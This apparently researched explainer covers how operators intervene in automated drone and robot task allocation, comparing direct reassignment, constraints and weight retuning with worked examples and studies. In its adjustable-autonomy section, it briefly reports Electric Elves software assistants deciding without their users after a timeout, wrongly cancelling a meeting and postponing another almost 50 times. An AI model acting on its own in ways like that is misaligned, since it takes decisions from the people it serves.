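# Reassigning drones directly or changing the planner's goals: how operators intervene in automated task allocation

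## How a planner divides tasks among vehicles, and where an operator can step in

In automated task allocation, software called the planner decides which vehicle in a group does which job. The vehicles may be drones, uncrewed boats or ground robots, and the jobs may be searching places, delivering supplies or following targets. A person called the operator supervises the vehicles and may change their plan.

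A planner uses only the factors its designers have quantified, usually distances, times, risks and the equipment each vehicle carries. Guillet, Grand and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Consensus-based Task Allocation Algorithms with Bid Intercession to Foster Mixed-Initiative*, give the example of an earthquake rescue. The software sends a heavy ground robot with medical supplies because it is nearest, but the operator knows that the building is unstable and that a power line lies across the robot's route. The operator has to change the plan, and the several ways to do so differ a good deal in how they affect the other vehicles.

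### One operator, several vehicles

Engineers call the operator's job supervisory control. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition: a person sends commands to a computer and reads its feedback from time to time, and the computer runs the process in between. The paper describes drone control as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next covers navigation, which includes waypoints, arrival times and no-fly zones. The outermost manages the mission and the sensors, and includes task allocation. If an inner loop fails, every loop outside it fails too, so a person who has to hand-fly one aircraft has little attention left for anything else.

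Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared earlier studies to see how many vehicles one person could handle. Operators who did either the navigation or the mission management by hand could handle one or two. The number rose to four or five when software helped with navigation and proposed mission decisions for the operator to approve. It reached eight to twelve only when the software went ahead unless the operator vetoed it in time, and the twelve were Tomahawk missiles, which need little steering. These numbers show a trend more than a limit. All the studies of drones and missiles ran in simulators, most judged performance by expert observation, and Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned the levels of automation themselves after the studies were done.

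Armies now use some of this in the field. InternetUA's *Групове керування дронами* (2026), a Ukrainian news item on group control of drones, describes a system that automates flight and navigation but leaves the choice of destination to the operator. One operator marks the destination on a map, and the software plots a route for each aircraft. The drones take off in turn, fly without GPS and keep clear of one another, and the operator takes manual control only for the last stretch. One battalion doubled the cargo it delivered by drone within a month, according to a regional recruitment office. The United States is seeking a broader system. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) carries a November announcement about the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a programme for software that lets one person direct a mixed fleet in several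 domains.

The main reason to automate allocation as well is the number of possible plans. Ten drones can be assigned to ten tasks, one each, in 3,628,800 ways. If a drone may take several tasks and their order matters, four drones and ten tasks allow just over a billion plans. Cummings, How and colleagues (2011) write in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that software plans in seconds, while people take minutes or hours. They also call such planners brittle, because an event that nobody modelled can leave the software with a poor plan. For that reason, they keep an operator who can redirect it.

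### The allocation problem

In this example, a planner assigns tasks 1, 2 and 3 to drones A, B and C. An allocation is a complete assignment of tasks to drones, such as A1 B2 C3, which gives task 1 to A, task 2 to B and task 3 to C. For each pairing of drone and task, the planner has the flight time in minutes and a number of exposure points, which rates how exposed the drone would be to detection or fire on that flight.

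| Drone | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 min, 4 points | 6 min, 1 point | 8 min, 0 points |
| B | 4 min, 1 point | 3 min, 3 points | 4 min, 4 points |
| C | 4 min, 2 points | 5 min, 1 point | 5 min, 3 points |

The planner chooses between allocations by scoring each one with a formula called an objective function. Here the score is the total flight minutes plus 0.25 times the total exposure, and the planner picks the allocation with the lowest score. The 0.25 is a weight, a number that sets how much one goal counts in the score, so four points of exposure count as much as one minute of flight.

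A constraint is a rule that every allocation must satisfy, even if breaking it would improve the score by saving time. The example starts with two constraints. Each task gets exactly one drone, and each drone gets exactly one task, which leaves six possible allocations.

| Allocation | Minutes | Exposure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 B2 C3 | 10 | 10 | 12.5 |
| A1 B3 C2 | 11 | 9 | 13.25 |
| A2 B1 C3 | 15 | 5 | 16.25 |
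| A2 B3 C1 | 14 | 7 | 15.75 |
| A3 B1 C2 | 17 | 2 | 17.5 |
| A3 B2 C1 | 15 | 5 | 16.25 |

A1 B2 C3 has the best score, 12.5, and is both the fastest plan and the most exposed. A3 B1 C2 would have eight fewer points of exposure but take seven minutes longer. At this weight, eight points count for only two minutes, so this plan, the safest, ranks last.

Plans A2 B1 C3 and A3 B2 C1 both come to 15 minutes and 5 points, so the formula scores them equally whatever the weight. No drone has the same task in both plans, though, and an operator might care very much which one the drones fly.

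The planner's choice also depends on how its formula combines the vehicles' routes. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) scores robot teams by total travel in one comparison and by the longest route any robot covers in another. Minimising total travel can favour giving neighbouring targets to a few robots, while minimising the longest route rewards spreading the work. A planner that scored only the longest flight would rate A1 B2 C3 and A1 B3 C2 as equal, because the longest flight in each is five minutes.

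### A central optimizer

A central optimizer collects all these numbers and searches for the allocation with the best score. With six plans, it can try every one. For larger problems that also match one task to each drone, the Hungarian method, an algorithm from 1955, finds the best matching without listing all the plans. Giving each drone a sequence of tasks is much harder. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) classes this problem as NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

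The task allocation problem is often written as a mixed-integer linear program. Variables that are either 0 or 1 represent who does what, and a solver looks for the values that give the best score within the constraints. Lippi and Marino (2021) do this in *A Mixed-Integer Linear Programming Formulation for Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* for two robot arms and a human worker who share an assembly job. Their objective function combines the finishing time of the last task, the quality of the work and the workload. Their constraints prevent any agent from doing two tasks at once, make some tasks wait for others, and require a minimum quality for each task.

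The planner therefore treats quality as both a goal and a constraint. It can trade a little quality for a faster finish, but it cannot go below the minimum, however much time that would save. An operator who wants to change a plan must often choose between the same two methods, adjusting a goal or imposing a constraint.

Conditions change during the work, so planners compute the allocation more than once. Each new computation is called a replan, and the operator, a timer or an event can start it. Lippi and Marino's system monitors the state of the agents, including human fatigue, and reallocates the remaining tasks if the old plan no longer suits the conditions.

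*Strategic and Robust Task Allocation for Combat Objectives in Adversarial Multi-Agent Environments* (Peché, Matveev and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner built as a research prototype for the video game *World of Tanks: HEAT*. It uses a timer to replan every three seconds, assigning computer-controlled vehicles to the bases that two teams fight over. Each time, a trained model estimates values such as a vehicle's travel time to each base and its chance of surviving there. The planner combines these estimates with hand-written rules to score each pairing of vehicle and base, and a solver picks the best assignment for the whole team. The solver can send several vehicles to the same base, which the plain Hungarian method does not allow. Replanning this often could easily send a vehicle back and forth as the scores shift, so the planner uses constraints and penalties to keep assignments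 stable.

### An auction among the vehicles

A central optimizer concentrates communication, computing and decision authority in one node, as Lott and Honary point out. Alternatively, the vehicles can allocate tasks among themselves. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents the most prominent method of this type, the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA).

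CBBA alternates between bidding and settling conflicts. In the bidding phase, each vehicle builds its own list of tasks, called the bundle, without exchanging messages. For every task not yet in its bundle, it calculates how much the value of its plan would rise if it inserted the task at the best point in its route. This marginal gain is the vehicle's bid. Among the tasks on which its bid beats the best one it knows of, the vehicle adds the task with the largest gain. It then recalculates its bids for the longer route and repeats these steps until the bundle is full or no winnable task remains.

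Because the vehicles build their bundles separately, the bundles overlap. In the second phase, the vehicles send their bids to their neighbours, without having to share their positions or routes, and each task goes to the highest bidder. When a vehicle learns it has lost a task, it drops that task and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated the gains from those later tasks assuming the lost task was in its route. It then bids again. The rounds repeat until no two vehicles claim the same task.

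The three drones can run this auction with one task each. CBBA is designed to maximize total reward, so let each pairing be worth 10 minus its minutes and its weighted exposure. Drone A's flight to task 1 takes 2 minutes and has 4 points of exposure, weighted by a quarter, for a total penalty of 3, so A bids 7. C also prefers task 1 and bids 5.5, while B bids 6.25 on task 2. After the drones exchange bids, A keeps task 1. C's 4.75 on task 2 does not beat B's 6.25, so C takes task 3 at 4.25. No conflict remains, and the result is A1 B2 C3, the same as the central optimizer's plan.

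The auction and the central optimizer agree partly by luck. With a weight of 0.75 on exposure, all three drones would bid on task 1 first, and B would win it with 5.25 against A's 5 and C's 4.5. C would then beat A to task 2, leaving A with task 3. The auction would end at A3 B1 C2, with a score of 18.5, while a central optimizer with the same weight would still choose A1 B2 C3, at 17.5. The auction doesn't check whether the team would do better if B gave up a task it won by only 0.25. The same weights can therefore give every drone a different task depending on the planner, so an operator who changes a weight needs to know which kind of planner will use it.

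*Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) gives the standard guarantee for auctions of this type, which is that they collect at least half of the best possible total, provided that a task never becomes more valuable because the allocation already includes others. (In the example with the weight of 0.75, the auction collects 11.5 of a possible 12.5.) The guarantee doesn't apply to many realistic missions because they break that condition. For example, a delivery may be worth little until another vehicle has cleared the road.

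CBBA is attractive because it is fast. In OPS-USERS, an MIT test bed that used it, planning for four vehicles and ten tasks took less than a second, even with a billion possible plans. Cummings, How and colleagues also report that CBBA always reaches an allocation without conflicts if the vehicles' communication network is connected. Radio links in the field are less dependable. When Lott and Honary simulated lost messages, some methods, including CBBA's asynchronous variant, no longer settled on an allocation or no longer assigned exactly one robot to each target.

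The other difficulty is that tasks can appear or change mid-mission, which *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) identifies as a primary problem for CBBA in realistic use. The rule about dropping later tasks helps explain why. A new bid on one early task can make a vehicle release the rest of its bundle. Those tasks then go back to auction, which may affect vehicles that had no connection with the original change. An operator's intervention can have the same effect.

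### Where the operator can step in

Suppose the operator objects to sending drone A to task 1 in the allocation A1 B2 C3, where it collects four points of exposure. In direct reassignment, the operator manually gives a drone a different task, such as moving A to task 3, and must deal with whatever that leaves undone. The operator can instead add a constraint, such as a lock that fixes one vehicle to one task, and the planner recomputes the rest of the allocation within it. In retuning, the operator changes the weights of the objective function, such as by making exposure count for more, and the planner recomputes the whole allocation.

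## What it means for a plan to keep the operator's intent

An operator may take a drone off a task for any of several reasons, but the planner usually receives only the instruction. The operator's intent also includes what they want the plan to achieve or avoid, and why. Two operators who give the same instruction for different reasons can get the same new plan, which may keep one operator's intent but not the other's.

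### An assignment, a priority or a ban

Sometimes the operator wants a particular assignment, such as "A should take task 2", perhaps because A carries the right camera. Sometimes the operator wants a change of priority, such as "searching matters more now" or, for the three drones in the example, "stay out of sight, even if it takes longer". A priority doesn't specify a vehicle, and many allocations can satisfy it to some degree. The operator may also want a prohibition, such as "nobody goes to task 2", because a medical team has set up there and a drone overhead could draw fire. The prohibition covers every vehicle, including any that the planner might later send.

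*Delegation Architectures* (Miller, 2005) lists five ways to delegate work to uncrewed vehicles and pairs each with a duty for the subordinate, which may be software. A supervisor can set a goal, which the subordinate should reach by any available means, or give a plan, which it should follow whatever the outcome. The supervisor can also name things to avoid, stipulate actions or states that the plan must include, or state a policy, which is a general ranking of better and worse outcomes. Under this scheme, a particular assignment is a stipulation, a prohibition is a thing to avoid, and a change of priority is a policy.

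A subordinate that cannot meet a stipulation or respect a ban must report it, but under a policy it only has to do as well as it can. A planner never clearly fails to follow a priority, so an operator who wanted to ban drones from an area but expressed this as a priority gets no warning when one enters.

Miller's prototype planned missions for teams of uncrewed combat aircraft. The user chose a type of mission, such as an attack on an airfield, and specified the target, the home base and a few other points. The software could then fill in the rest. It could not yet accept bans such as "do not fly through this valley", though Miller expected that supporting them would take little more than an addition to the interface.

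### The forbidden task

The planner has chosen A1 B2 C3, with a score of 12.5, when the operator hears about the medical team at task 2. Drone B is on its way there, so the operator takes it off task 2 and fixes it to task 3. Of the two allocations with B on task 3, the planner picks the better one, A1 B3 C2, which scores 13.25. This allocation follows the operator's instruction but sends C to task 2, when the operator wanted no drone there.

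The planner made no error in doing so, because each task still had to get exactly one drone. Moving B left task 2 vacant, and the planner filled it. The operator could also bar C from task 2. Only A2 B3 C1 would then remain, at 15.75, and A would go to task 2 instead. Barring A too would leave no allocation, because all six plans assign a drone to task 2.

What the operator needs is a ban on task 2 for every vehicle. To apply it, the planner must also give up the rules that every task gets a drone and every drone gets a task. It then has three drones for two tasks, and its best plan is A1 B3 with C idle, at a score of 8. (The score has fallen from 12.5 because the drones do less work, so the two numbers do not show that the plan has improved.)

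The operator might try to get the same result by making task 2 less important. Suppose that the planner may skip task 2, but adds the value of the task to the score if it does. Skipping then costs 8 plus that value, while doing all three tasks costs 12.5, so the planner drops task 2 only when its value is below 4.5. At a value of 4, the plan without task 2 scores 12 and wins by half a point. On the operator's screen, this looks just like a ban. Then the wind changes, and B's flight to task 2 shortens from three minutes to two. The full plan now scores 11.5, and the next replan sends B back to the medical team, although nobody has changed an instruction. (A value of zero would hold in this example, because every flight adds something to the score.)

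### Side effects and necessary consequences

A side effect is a change in the plan that the operator did not ask for and would not have approved. C's flight to task 2 is a clear example. But many unrequested changes are harmless, and some are unavoidable. If the operator locks A to task 2, B has to give up that task and another drone has to take over task 1. The planner cannot carry out the instruction any other way, so an operator who looked at the plan would normally accept these changes.

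With A locked to task 2, the planner picks A2 B3 C1, at 15.75, and all three drones change tasks. C did not have to move, because A2 B1 C3 also puts A on task 2, leaves C on task 3 and scores only half a point worse. Whether C's move counts as a side effect depends on what the operator wants. The operator would probably give up the half point if C is already close to task 3, but may prefer the better score if no drone has taken off. Even a change that the lock makes necessary may be unwanted. An operator who learned that the lock forced B over a gun position, for example, might prefer to withdraw the lock. The planner should report a conflict of that kind before it acts.

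Identifying what an instruction changed also requires a baseline to compare the new plan with. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) addresses the choice of baseline for software agents that should avoid damaging their surroundings. Comparing with the starting state can attribute to the agent changes that it did not cause, so the method compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Similarly, in a fleet, if C's battery runs low just as the operator locks A, the planner might have moved C anyway. The fair comparison is with the plan the planner would have computed at that moment without the lock, which takes one extra run to find.

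Researchers have also tried to make agents avoid side effects without listing everything people would object to. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) recounts that early proposals penalised large or irreversible changes, and that a later one penalises actions that greatly alter how well the agent could pursue other goals. A simple equivalent for a planner is a penalty for every drone that changes tasks. In the case above, a penalty of more than half a point per drone would make the planner choose A2 B1 C3 and leave C on its current task. The penalty would not help the medical team, because with B fixed to task 3, the plan that moves the fewest drones still sends C to task 2.

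### Measures of preserved intent, and what they miss

Nobody can observe intent directly, so designers and experimenters have to measure things that tend to accompany it. The easiest to check is compliance at the next replan, which is whether the operator's change remains after the planner recomputes. This detects software that undoes the operator's work, but it does not show whether the plan serves the purpose of the change. B stayed on task 3 as instructed, for example, while C flew to task 2. The check also covers too short a time, since the plan with a value of 4 on task 2 passes at every replan until the wind changes.

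Breaches of orders are closer to what an operator fears, and an MIT experiment on adjustable weights counted breaches of the rules of engagement. Such a count would include C at task 2 only if somebody had entered the ban as an order. For attacks, official policy also calls for human judgment, and a count of breaches doesn't show whether anyone exercised it.

Another option is to count the vehicles that changed tasks although the operator gave no instruction about them. In the example, the count is one when C flies to the forbidden task and two when the operator locks A to task 2, so the plan that endangers the medical team scores better than the one the operator may be quite happy with. The count is even less informative after a change of priority, because the operator expected drones to change tasks.

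Repeated corrections reflect the operator's own opinion more than the other counts do. An operator who kept reassigning task 2 as it moved from drone to drone would make three corrections in a row, which strongly suggests that the instruction did not match the intent. A lack of corrections is harder to interpret, because the operator may be satisfied or may be busy with another vehicle and unaware of where C has gone. A second correction also sometimes reflects new information rather than a problem with how the planner handled the first.

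The last measure is how closely the plan's balance of speed and exposure matches the balance the operator asked for. It suits a change of priority well but captures nothing else. For example, it cannot distinguish A2 B1 C3 from A3 B2 C1, because the two plans tie on both minutes and exposure. Both plans also send a drone to task 2.

Armies face a related difficulty when they test human subordinates. Stewart's *Mission Command* (2009) reviews an experiment by Lawrence Shattuck of the US Military Academy, in which company commanders received a battalion's orders and then had to respond to two changes in the situation. The battalion commanders judged that the responses matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases. The researchers later discounted six of the 17. In three of those six, the subordinate had chosen a substantially different action, but the superior had judged that the subordinate was thinking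 along the right lines.

Stewart objects that the test measured whether subordinates chose the action their superior had in mind, though a different action might also have fit the intent. Some of the 15 failures may have been actions of this kind. The objection also applies to planners. An operator who wants A on task 2 and pictures A2 B3 C1 has no reason to reject A2 B1 C3 just because it differs from what they pictured.

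### When a new path still matches the intent

Researchers have developed the comparison of priorities in some detail, but for a single robot's route rather than a fleet's tasks. Shaikh and Goodrich (2018), in *When does a human replan?*, treat intent as a trade-off between three objectives: going quickly, stealthily and efficiently. The person mixes three colours on a screen, one for each objective, and picks a path that suits the mixture. The software scores every path on the same objectives and treats the scores and the person's mixture as two vectors, with one coordinate per objective. It measures the match as the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and falls as the angle grows.

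Enemies move while the robot travels, so a path that began as stealthy may not stay so. The software therefore keeps computing new paths and sometimes offers one to the person, who can switch or stay. It does this when a timer runs out or when the cosine for the current path drops below a threshold, which indicates a mismatch. It also offers a new path that would pass obstacles on a different side from the current one, even if the balance of objectives is the same. This detour prompt catches differences that the cosine misses, since two paths can balance speed and stealth identically and still differ in a way the person cares about. The person can also pause the robot and replan at any time.

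The 2018 paper proposed this scheme but left the user study for future work. A year later, Shaikh and Goodrich, in *Intent-based Robotic Path-Replanning*, asked 50 online workers to rate still images of the three automatic prompts from 1 (most favourable) to 5. Timed prompts averaged 2.87, close to neutral, and detour prompts averaged 1.81. The paper gives 1.82 for mismatch prompts, but the figures in its table average about 2.0. By either figure, the workers preferred them to timed prompts. The workers were not supervising a moving robot, though, and each kind of prompt had only three images. One of the timed images scored about as well as the typical mismatch image, so the workers may have been judging whether the path needed changing at that moment more than what had triggered the prompt.

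*A Measure to Match Robot Plans to Human Intent* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2020) describes a flaw in the cosine. Suppose a person cares most about speed and sets speed to 0.9 and stealth to 0.1. The robot starts along a path whose scores match exactly. Then the enemies move away, and the path's stealth score rises to 0.7 while its speed score stays at 0.9. The path is now stealthier and just as fast, but the angle between the arrows has grown to more than 30 degrees, so the software requests a new plan.

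Their replacement, the intent threshold margin, treats the person's numbers as minimums. It measures how far the person would have to lower them before the path met them all, so a path is not penalized for being stealthier than requested. In a test, 47 people each ranked four paths on nine maps. Their average rankings correlated with the measure at 0.91. Individual rankings correlated less well, at 0.71 on average, and people seemed to agree more about which path was best than about how bad the others were. However, the maps did not change during the test, and the old measure ranked the paths in the same order on eight of the nine, so the result gives little reason to prefer the new measure. The argument for preferring it rests on the example of the departing enemies, which no user has yet judged.

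A minimum is already close to a constraint, and some designs treat the operator's intent as an actual constraint. *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes software that infers how the person sharing control of a robot intends to move, and a path planner that treats the inferred intention as a constraint. The person doesn't have to state their intention, but the planner must follow the inference even when it is wrong.

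### Commander's intent in a form that software can use

Armies use commander's intent to tell subordinates what to do when their orders no longer fit the situation. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses the Australian definition, which is a clear and concise expression of an operation's purpose, method and end state. A planner with this information could, in principle, work out that C should not replace B at task 2.

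Commanders do not always state what to avoid or why a mission matters. Stewart compares three studies of commanders' intent statements. In the early 1990s, the decision researcher Gary Klein sorted 35 statements from US Army exercises into seven components, of which "anti-goals", or outcomes to avoid, appeared least often. In a later survey, 76 members of the Australian forces rated anti-goals least important, and 103 British personnel who had to name the components themselves produced no equivalent. Only eight of the 35 American statements gave the mission's higher purpose. Some prohibitions probably appear elsewhere in the orders, but software that relied on statements like these would have much less information about what to avoid or the mission's purpose than about the plan itself.

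Hieb and Schade (2007), working on a proposed open standard for orders and reports called Battle Management Language, explain that a formal language for orders has two competing requirements. Software must be able to process an order without ambiguity, and the order must be rich enough to convey the commander's goals. SERC's *Use of STPA for analyzing information flows in distributed autonomous systems* (2024), a set of slides from a systems engineering research centre, cites a 2008 formula that divides intent into four parts, including an expanded purpose, key tasks and an end state. The formula has no separate part for things to avoid. According to the slides, writing intent down also has a practical use when one operator hands a vehicle over to another, or to a machine, because the two may have no chance to discuss it.

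CODORD, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, focuses more on prohibitions. According to SoldierMod, a defence trade publication, its software is meant to reason about regulations and back each answer with a proof that a compliance officer can follow. People could update the rules by speaking or by uploading a revised document. Applying the software to commander's intent is so far only a possibility.

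Hepworth and colleagues give a fictional example of a complete order of this kind. A commander sends a driverless vehicle to take a wounded soldier to surgery, picks one of three routes, and tells the vehicle to put concealment above speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure rises above the normal limits, and send a recommendation if a deviation adds more than 5 percent to the journey. It slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 percent, and only informs the commander. Then a fallen tree forces a detour of 7 percent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without an answer, and the commander approves when the news arrives. A count of breaches would include this detour, although the vehicle did what the commander wanted.

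The story ends well because the commander was willing to waive the 5 percent. If the order had been to keep out of a village, a vehicle that relaxed it during a radio blackout could have done great harm. A number or place name alone does not indicate whether the software may relax an order for the sake of the mission, so the commander has to specify this when giving the order.

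## Reassigning one vehicle by hand

A direct reassignment contains less information than a written order. It specifies a drone and a task, and the drone changes course to carry out the task. The operator has to fit the change into the rest of the plan.

### From the command to the next replan

Drones A, B and C are flying tasks 1, 2 and 3 respectively when the operator sends A to task 2. Nothing else changes, so two drones are now on task 2 and none is on task 1. The three flights take 14 minutes in total instead of 10, and the fleet does one fewer task.

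The operator can repair the plan by sending B to task 1. The result, A2 B1 C3, scores 16.25. It takes five minutes longer than the original plan and has half the exposure, which may be what the operator wanted. A2 B3 C1 is half a point better, but few people would look for it when a simple swap works. Repairs get harder when the drones carry different equipment. If B could not do task 1, the operator would have to take a drone from another task and find cover for that task.

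When the planner next recomputes, it has only the drones' positions and the same objective function as before, unless something in its data marks the change as deliberate. A1 B2 C3 still has the best score, so A turns back towards the exposed task. If the planner recomputes every three seconds, like the *World of Tanks* planner, this could happen before the operator has given B its new task.

The swap may also survive by chance, depending on when the planner next recomputes. Suppose that each minute of flight brings a drone one minute closer to its current task and takes it one minute further from the other two. If the planner recomputes half a minute after the swap, going back to A1 B2 C3 scores 13 and continuing with A2 B1 C3 scores 14.75, so the planner undoes the swap. If it recomputes after a full minute, the scores are 13.5 and 13.25, and the swap stands.

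An auction also undoes the change. If the operator puts task 2 in A's bundle without changing the bids, A's bid for it is still 3.75 and B's is still 6.25. Once the drones compare bids, B keeps task 2 and A goes back to bidding for task 1.

Some systems end an override automatically. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a field study in which participants supervised a Boston Dynamics Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. When a participant placed a waypoint, the robot went there and then resumed its own exploration. This works well for freeing a robot from a dead end, because the order is no longer needed once the robot arrives. It would not keep the robot out of an area, since the robot could go back there as soon as it reached the waypoint.

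In other systems, the operator sends the reassignment as a request to the software that coordinates the fleet. *HECTOR* (2026) describes a run in which a surveillance job required more work than expected. The operator assigned robot 42 to help the team with one part of the job, and the system continued to coordinate the other robots, so the operator did not have to rearrange them by hand.

### Does the operator know better?

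Designers have three main reasons to let operators reassign a vehicle by hand. The operator may have information the model lacks, the effect is immediate and visible, and everyone can tell who is responsible.

In the earthquake rescue from the first section, only the operator knows about the unstable building. But an operator can also dislike a plan without knowing anything the planner doesn't. In *Interplay of Human and AI Solvers on a Planning Problem*, Ameri, Miloradović and colleagues tested how well people plan in that situation. Sixteen volunteers planned missions for underwater vehicles by drawing routes on a map. They had to assign each task to a vehicle with the right sensor and choose the order of the tasks, within a time limit of 4 to 10 minutes. They started from scratch in three of the six missions and tried to improve an existing plan in the other three.

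Ameri and colleagues compared the volunteers' best plans with those of a genetic algorithm, a solver that makes random changes to a set of plans and keeps the better ones. They also ran the solver starting from the plans the volunteers had drawn.

| Mission | Vehicles | Tasks | Solver alone, compared with people | Solver started from human plans, compared with solver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
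| New plan, small | 2 | 10 | better | same |
| New plan, medium | 3 | 23 | better | no significant difference |
| New plan, large | 4 | 32 | better | better |
| Revision, small | 2 | 10 | better | same |
| Revision, medium | 3 | 21 | no significant difference | better |
| Revision, large | 4 | 32 | better | better |

People working alone matched the solver only in the medium revision (p = 0.81). Combining the two also helped most visibly there, cutting the median cost, which reflects travel time, from 54,000 to 49,000. In the revision missions, the solver alone always started from the same plan, and its runs ended at almost the same cost. Ameri and colleagues think it was stuck at a local minimum, a plan that small changes cannot improve even though a better one exists. The human plans gave it more varied starting points. In the medium new-plan mission, some of the best results came from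 human plans that broke the rules.

This is good evidence for letting people suggest plans, but not for giving them the final decision. The solver could change any assignment a volunteer had made, and it improved on their plans largely by doing so. The gain may also depend on the time limit, since Ameri and colleagues expect that a solver allowed more computation could catch up without human help. After each attempt, the software also showed volunteers how far their plan was from the best one the solver had found in two hours, an advantage no operator in the field would have.

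In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested interventions during a mission. Twenty-seven people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could place one waypoint in each. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to compare how much ground the robot covered with and without the waypoint.

Intervention generally helped in three of the four tunnels, but in the other the robot did better alone. It had no serious trouble there until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one, and only a few participants noticed and corrected this. Experienced and intermediate participants did better than the robot did alone, but the novices' interventions made no significant difference. The novices still rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced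 group's 6.8 and well above the intermediates' 4.2.

An operator's certainty seems to be a poor predictor of whether an override will help, though only five participants were experienced and eight of the 27 gave no confidence rating. The study also used a single robot, so it could not measure the main drawback of an override in a fleet, which is that the waypoint can disrupt other vehicles' plans.

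### What the operator sees and answers for

The operator sees A turn towards task 2 right away. The gap at task 1 is easier to miss because nothing moves there. The planning tool in Ameri's experiment put an exclamation mark on any task visited by no vehicle or by more than one. A2 B2 C3 would have produced marks on tasks 1 and 2. Some volunteers still submitted faulty plans, so a warning does not guarantee a repair, at least under time pressure.

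The operator's view of the scene also affects how they allocate vehicles. In *The Future of Disaster Response*, Schurr, Marecki and colleagues describe DEFACTO, a University of Southern California prototype in which a commander directs a team of simulated fire engines. They asked 20 people to allocate engines to two burning buildings using a flat map, then showed them the same scene in three dimensions. Ninety percent changed their allocation, though the test did not measure whether the new allocations were better.

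The operator is clearly responsible for moving A, which the system's log can record, but it is less clear who is responsible for leaving task 1 uncovered. The operator never decided to abandon it, and the planner had covered it until the operator intervened. If the planner then sends A back and the drone is lost, responsibility for the loss is also unclear, because the operator can cite the order and the designers can cite the objective function.

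### How one decision disrupts a team

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied what happens to the rest of a team when software hands a decision to a person. Each team member has a role in a joint activity, and coordination constraints link the roles. For example, two roles may have to happen at the same time, or one may have to follow the other. When a member breaks such a constraint, the team incurs a miscoordination cost. If an operator takes away the drone that was clearing a road, the delivery vehicle behind it has to wait, even though nobody changed its orders.

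The idea came from problems with Electric Elves, a system in which software assistants arranged meetings and other daily business for a research group. In an early version, an assistant that needed a decision from its user waited until the user replied. If no reply came, colleagues were left waiting at the meeting. The researchers then let the assistant decide for itself if the user didn't answer within five minutes. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after the five minutes passed, and another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

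These failures came from waiting for a person, or from acting without one, and not from a person overruling the team. The model that Scerri and colleagues built in response applies more widely, though. It gives a decision made at time *t* a utility of EQ(*t*) − W(*t*), where EQ is the expected quality of the decision and W is the cost to the team of having waited that long. It then averages this over the times when an answer might come:

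EU = ∫ P(*t*) [EQ(*t*) − W(*t*)] d*t*

Here P(*t*) is the probability density of an answer at time *t*. Suppose the operator's decision is worth 10, the software's is worth 6, and each minute of waiting reduces the team's result by 1. Waiting then helps only if the operator answers in less than four minutes, so an operator with better judgment than the software can still make the team worse off by being slow.

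The model also allows the software to gain time by changing the coordination constraints. An assistant could announce a 15-minute delay to a meeting, which inconveniences the other attendees less than leaving them waiting with no news. In a fleet, the planner could hold back a delivery vehicle before the operator reassigns the drone it depends on. When the operator reassigns a drone directly, this step happens only if the operator thinks of it.

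Schurr, Marecki and colleagues applied these ideas to teams of fire engines in *The DEFACTO System* (2005). Three volunteers each spent about nine hours fighting simulated city fires with 4, 6 or 10 engines. In one mode, the volunteer allocated all the engines. In two others, the software allocated what it could, either engine by engine or as a team, and passed the remaining tasks to the volunteer. The researchers compared the number of buildings saved in these modes with the number saved when the software did everything.

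With four engines, the modes that involved a person did better than the software alone. When the team grew to six, the software alone saved more buildings, but two of the three volunteers saved fewer in the modes they shared with it. With ten, the software alone beat every other mode for two of the three volunteers.

Schurr and colleagues looked for the reason in the volunteers' orders. They report that the volunteers gave about as many orders with six engines as with four, although in one mode a volunteer's total fell from 116 to 58. The way they spread the engines changed more consistently. Each engine had a reasonable job, but the volunteers sent fewer engines to each fire, and a fire goes out sooner when several work on it together. Three volunteers are too few to say how common this is. They were also making decisions that the software had passed to them, so the experiment shows how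 human allocation can weaken a team but doesn't measure the effect of overruling the software.

### More vehicles than one person can correct

*The Future of Disaster Response* uses a mathematical model to explain why software tends to outperform people as the number of vehicles grows. In the model, a person makes better decisions than the software but starts later and can control only a limited number of vehicles. In a simplified version without the delay, suppose that each of the operator's assignments is worth 2, each of the software's is worth 1, and the operator can manage four vehicles. With four vehicles, the operator's total is 8 and the software's is 4. With eight, both totals are 8. With more than eight, the software's total is higher because the operator's stays at 8.

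The model predicts that the benefit of human control levels off. It doesn't predict the dip at six engines, because it assumes that people decide equally well however many vehicles they have. The experiment suggests that their decisions can get worse with more vehicles.

A common estimate of how many drones one operator can handle is fan-out, the average time between the interactions a drone needs divided by the time each interaction takes. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality display for supervising drone fleets, measured interaction times in three pilot studies. Taking manual control of a drone took about 38 seconds, including 5 seconds to understand the situation, and replanning its route took about 51 seconds. Combined with estimates of how often each event would occur, these times gave a fan-out of about ten drones. The main study then tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

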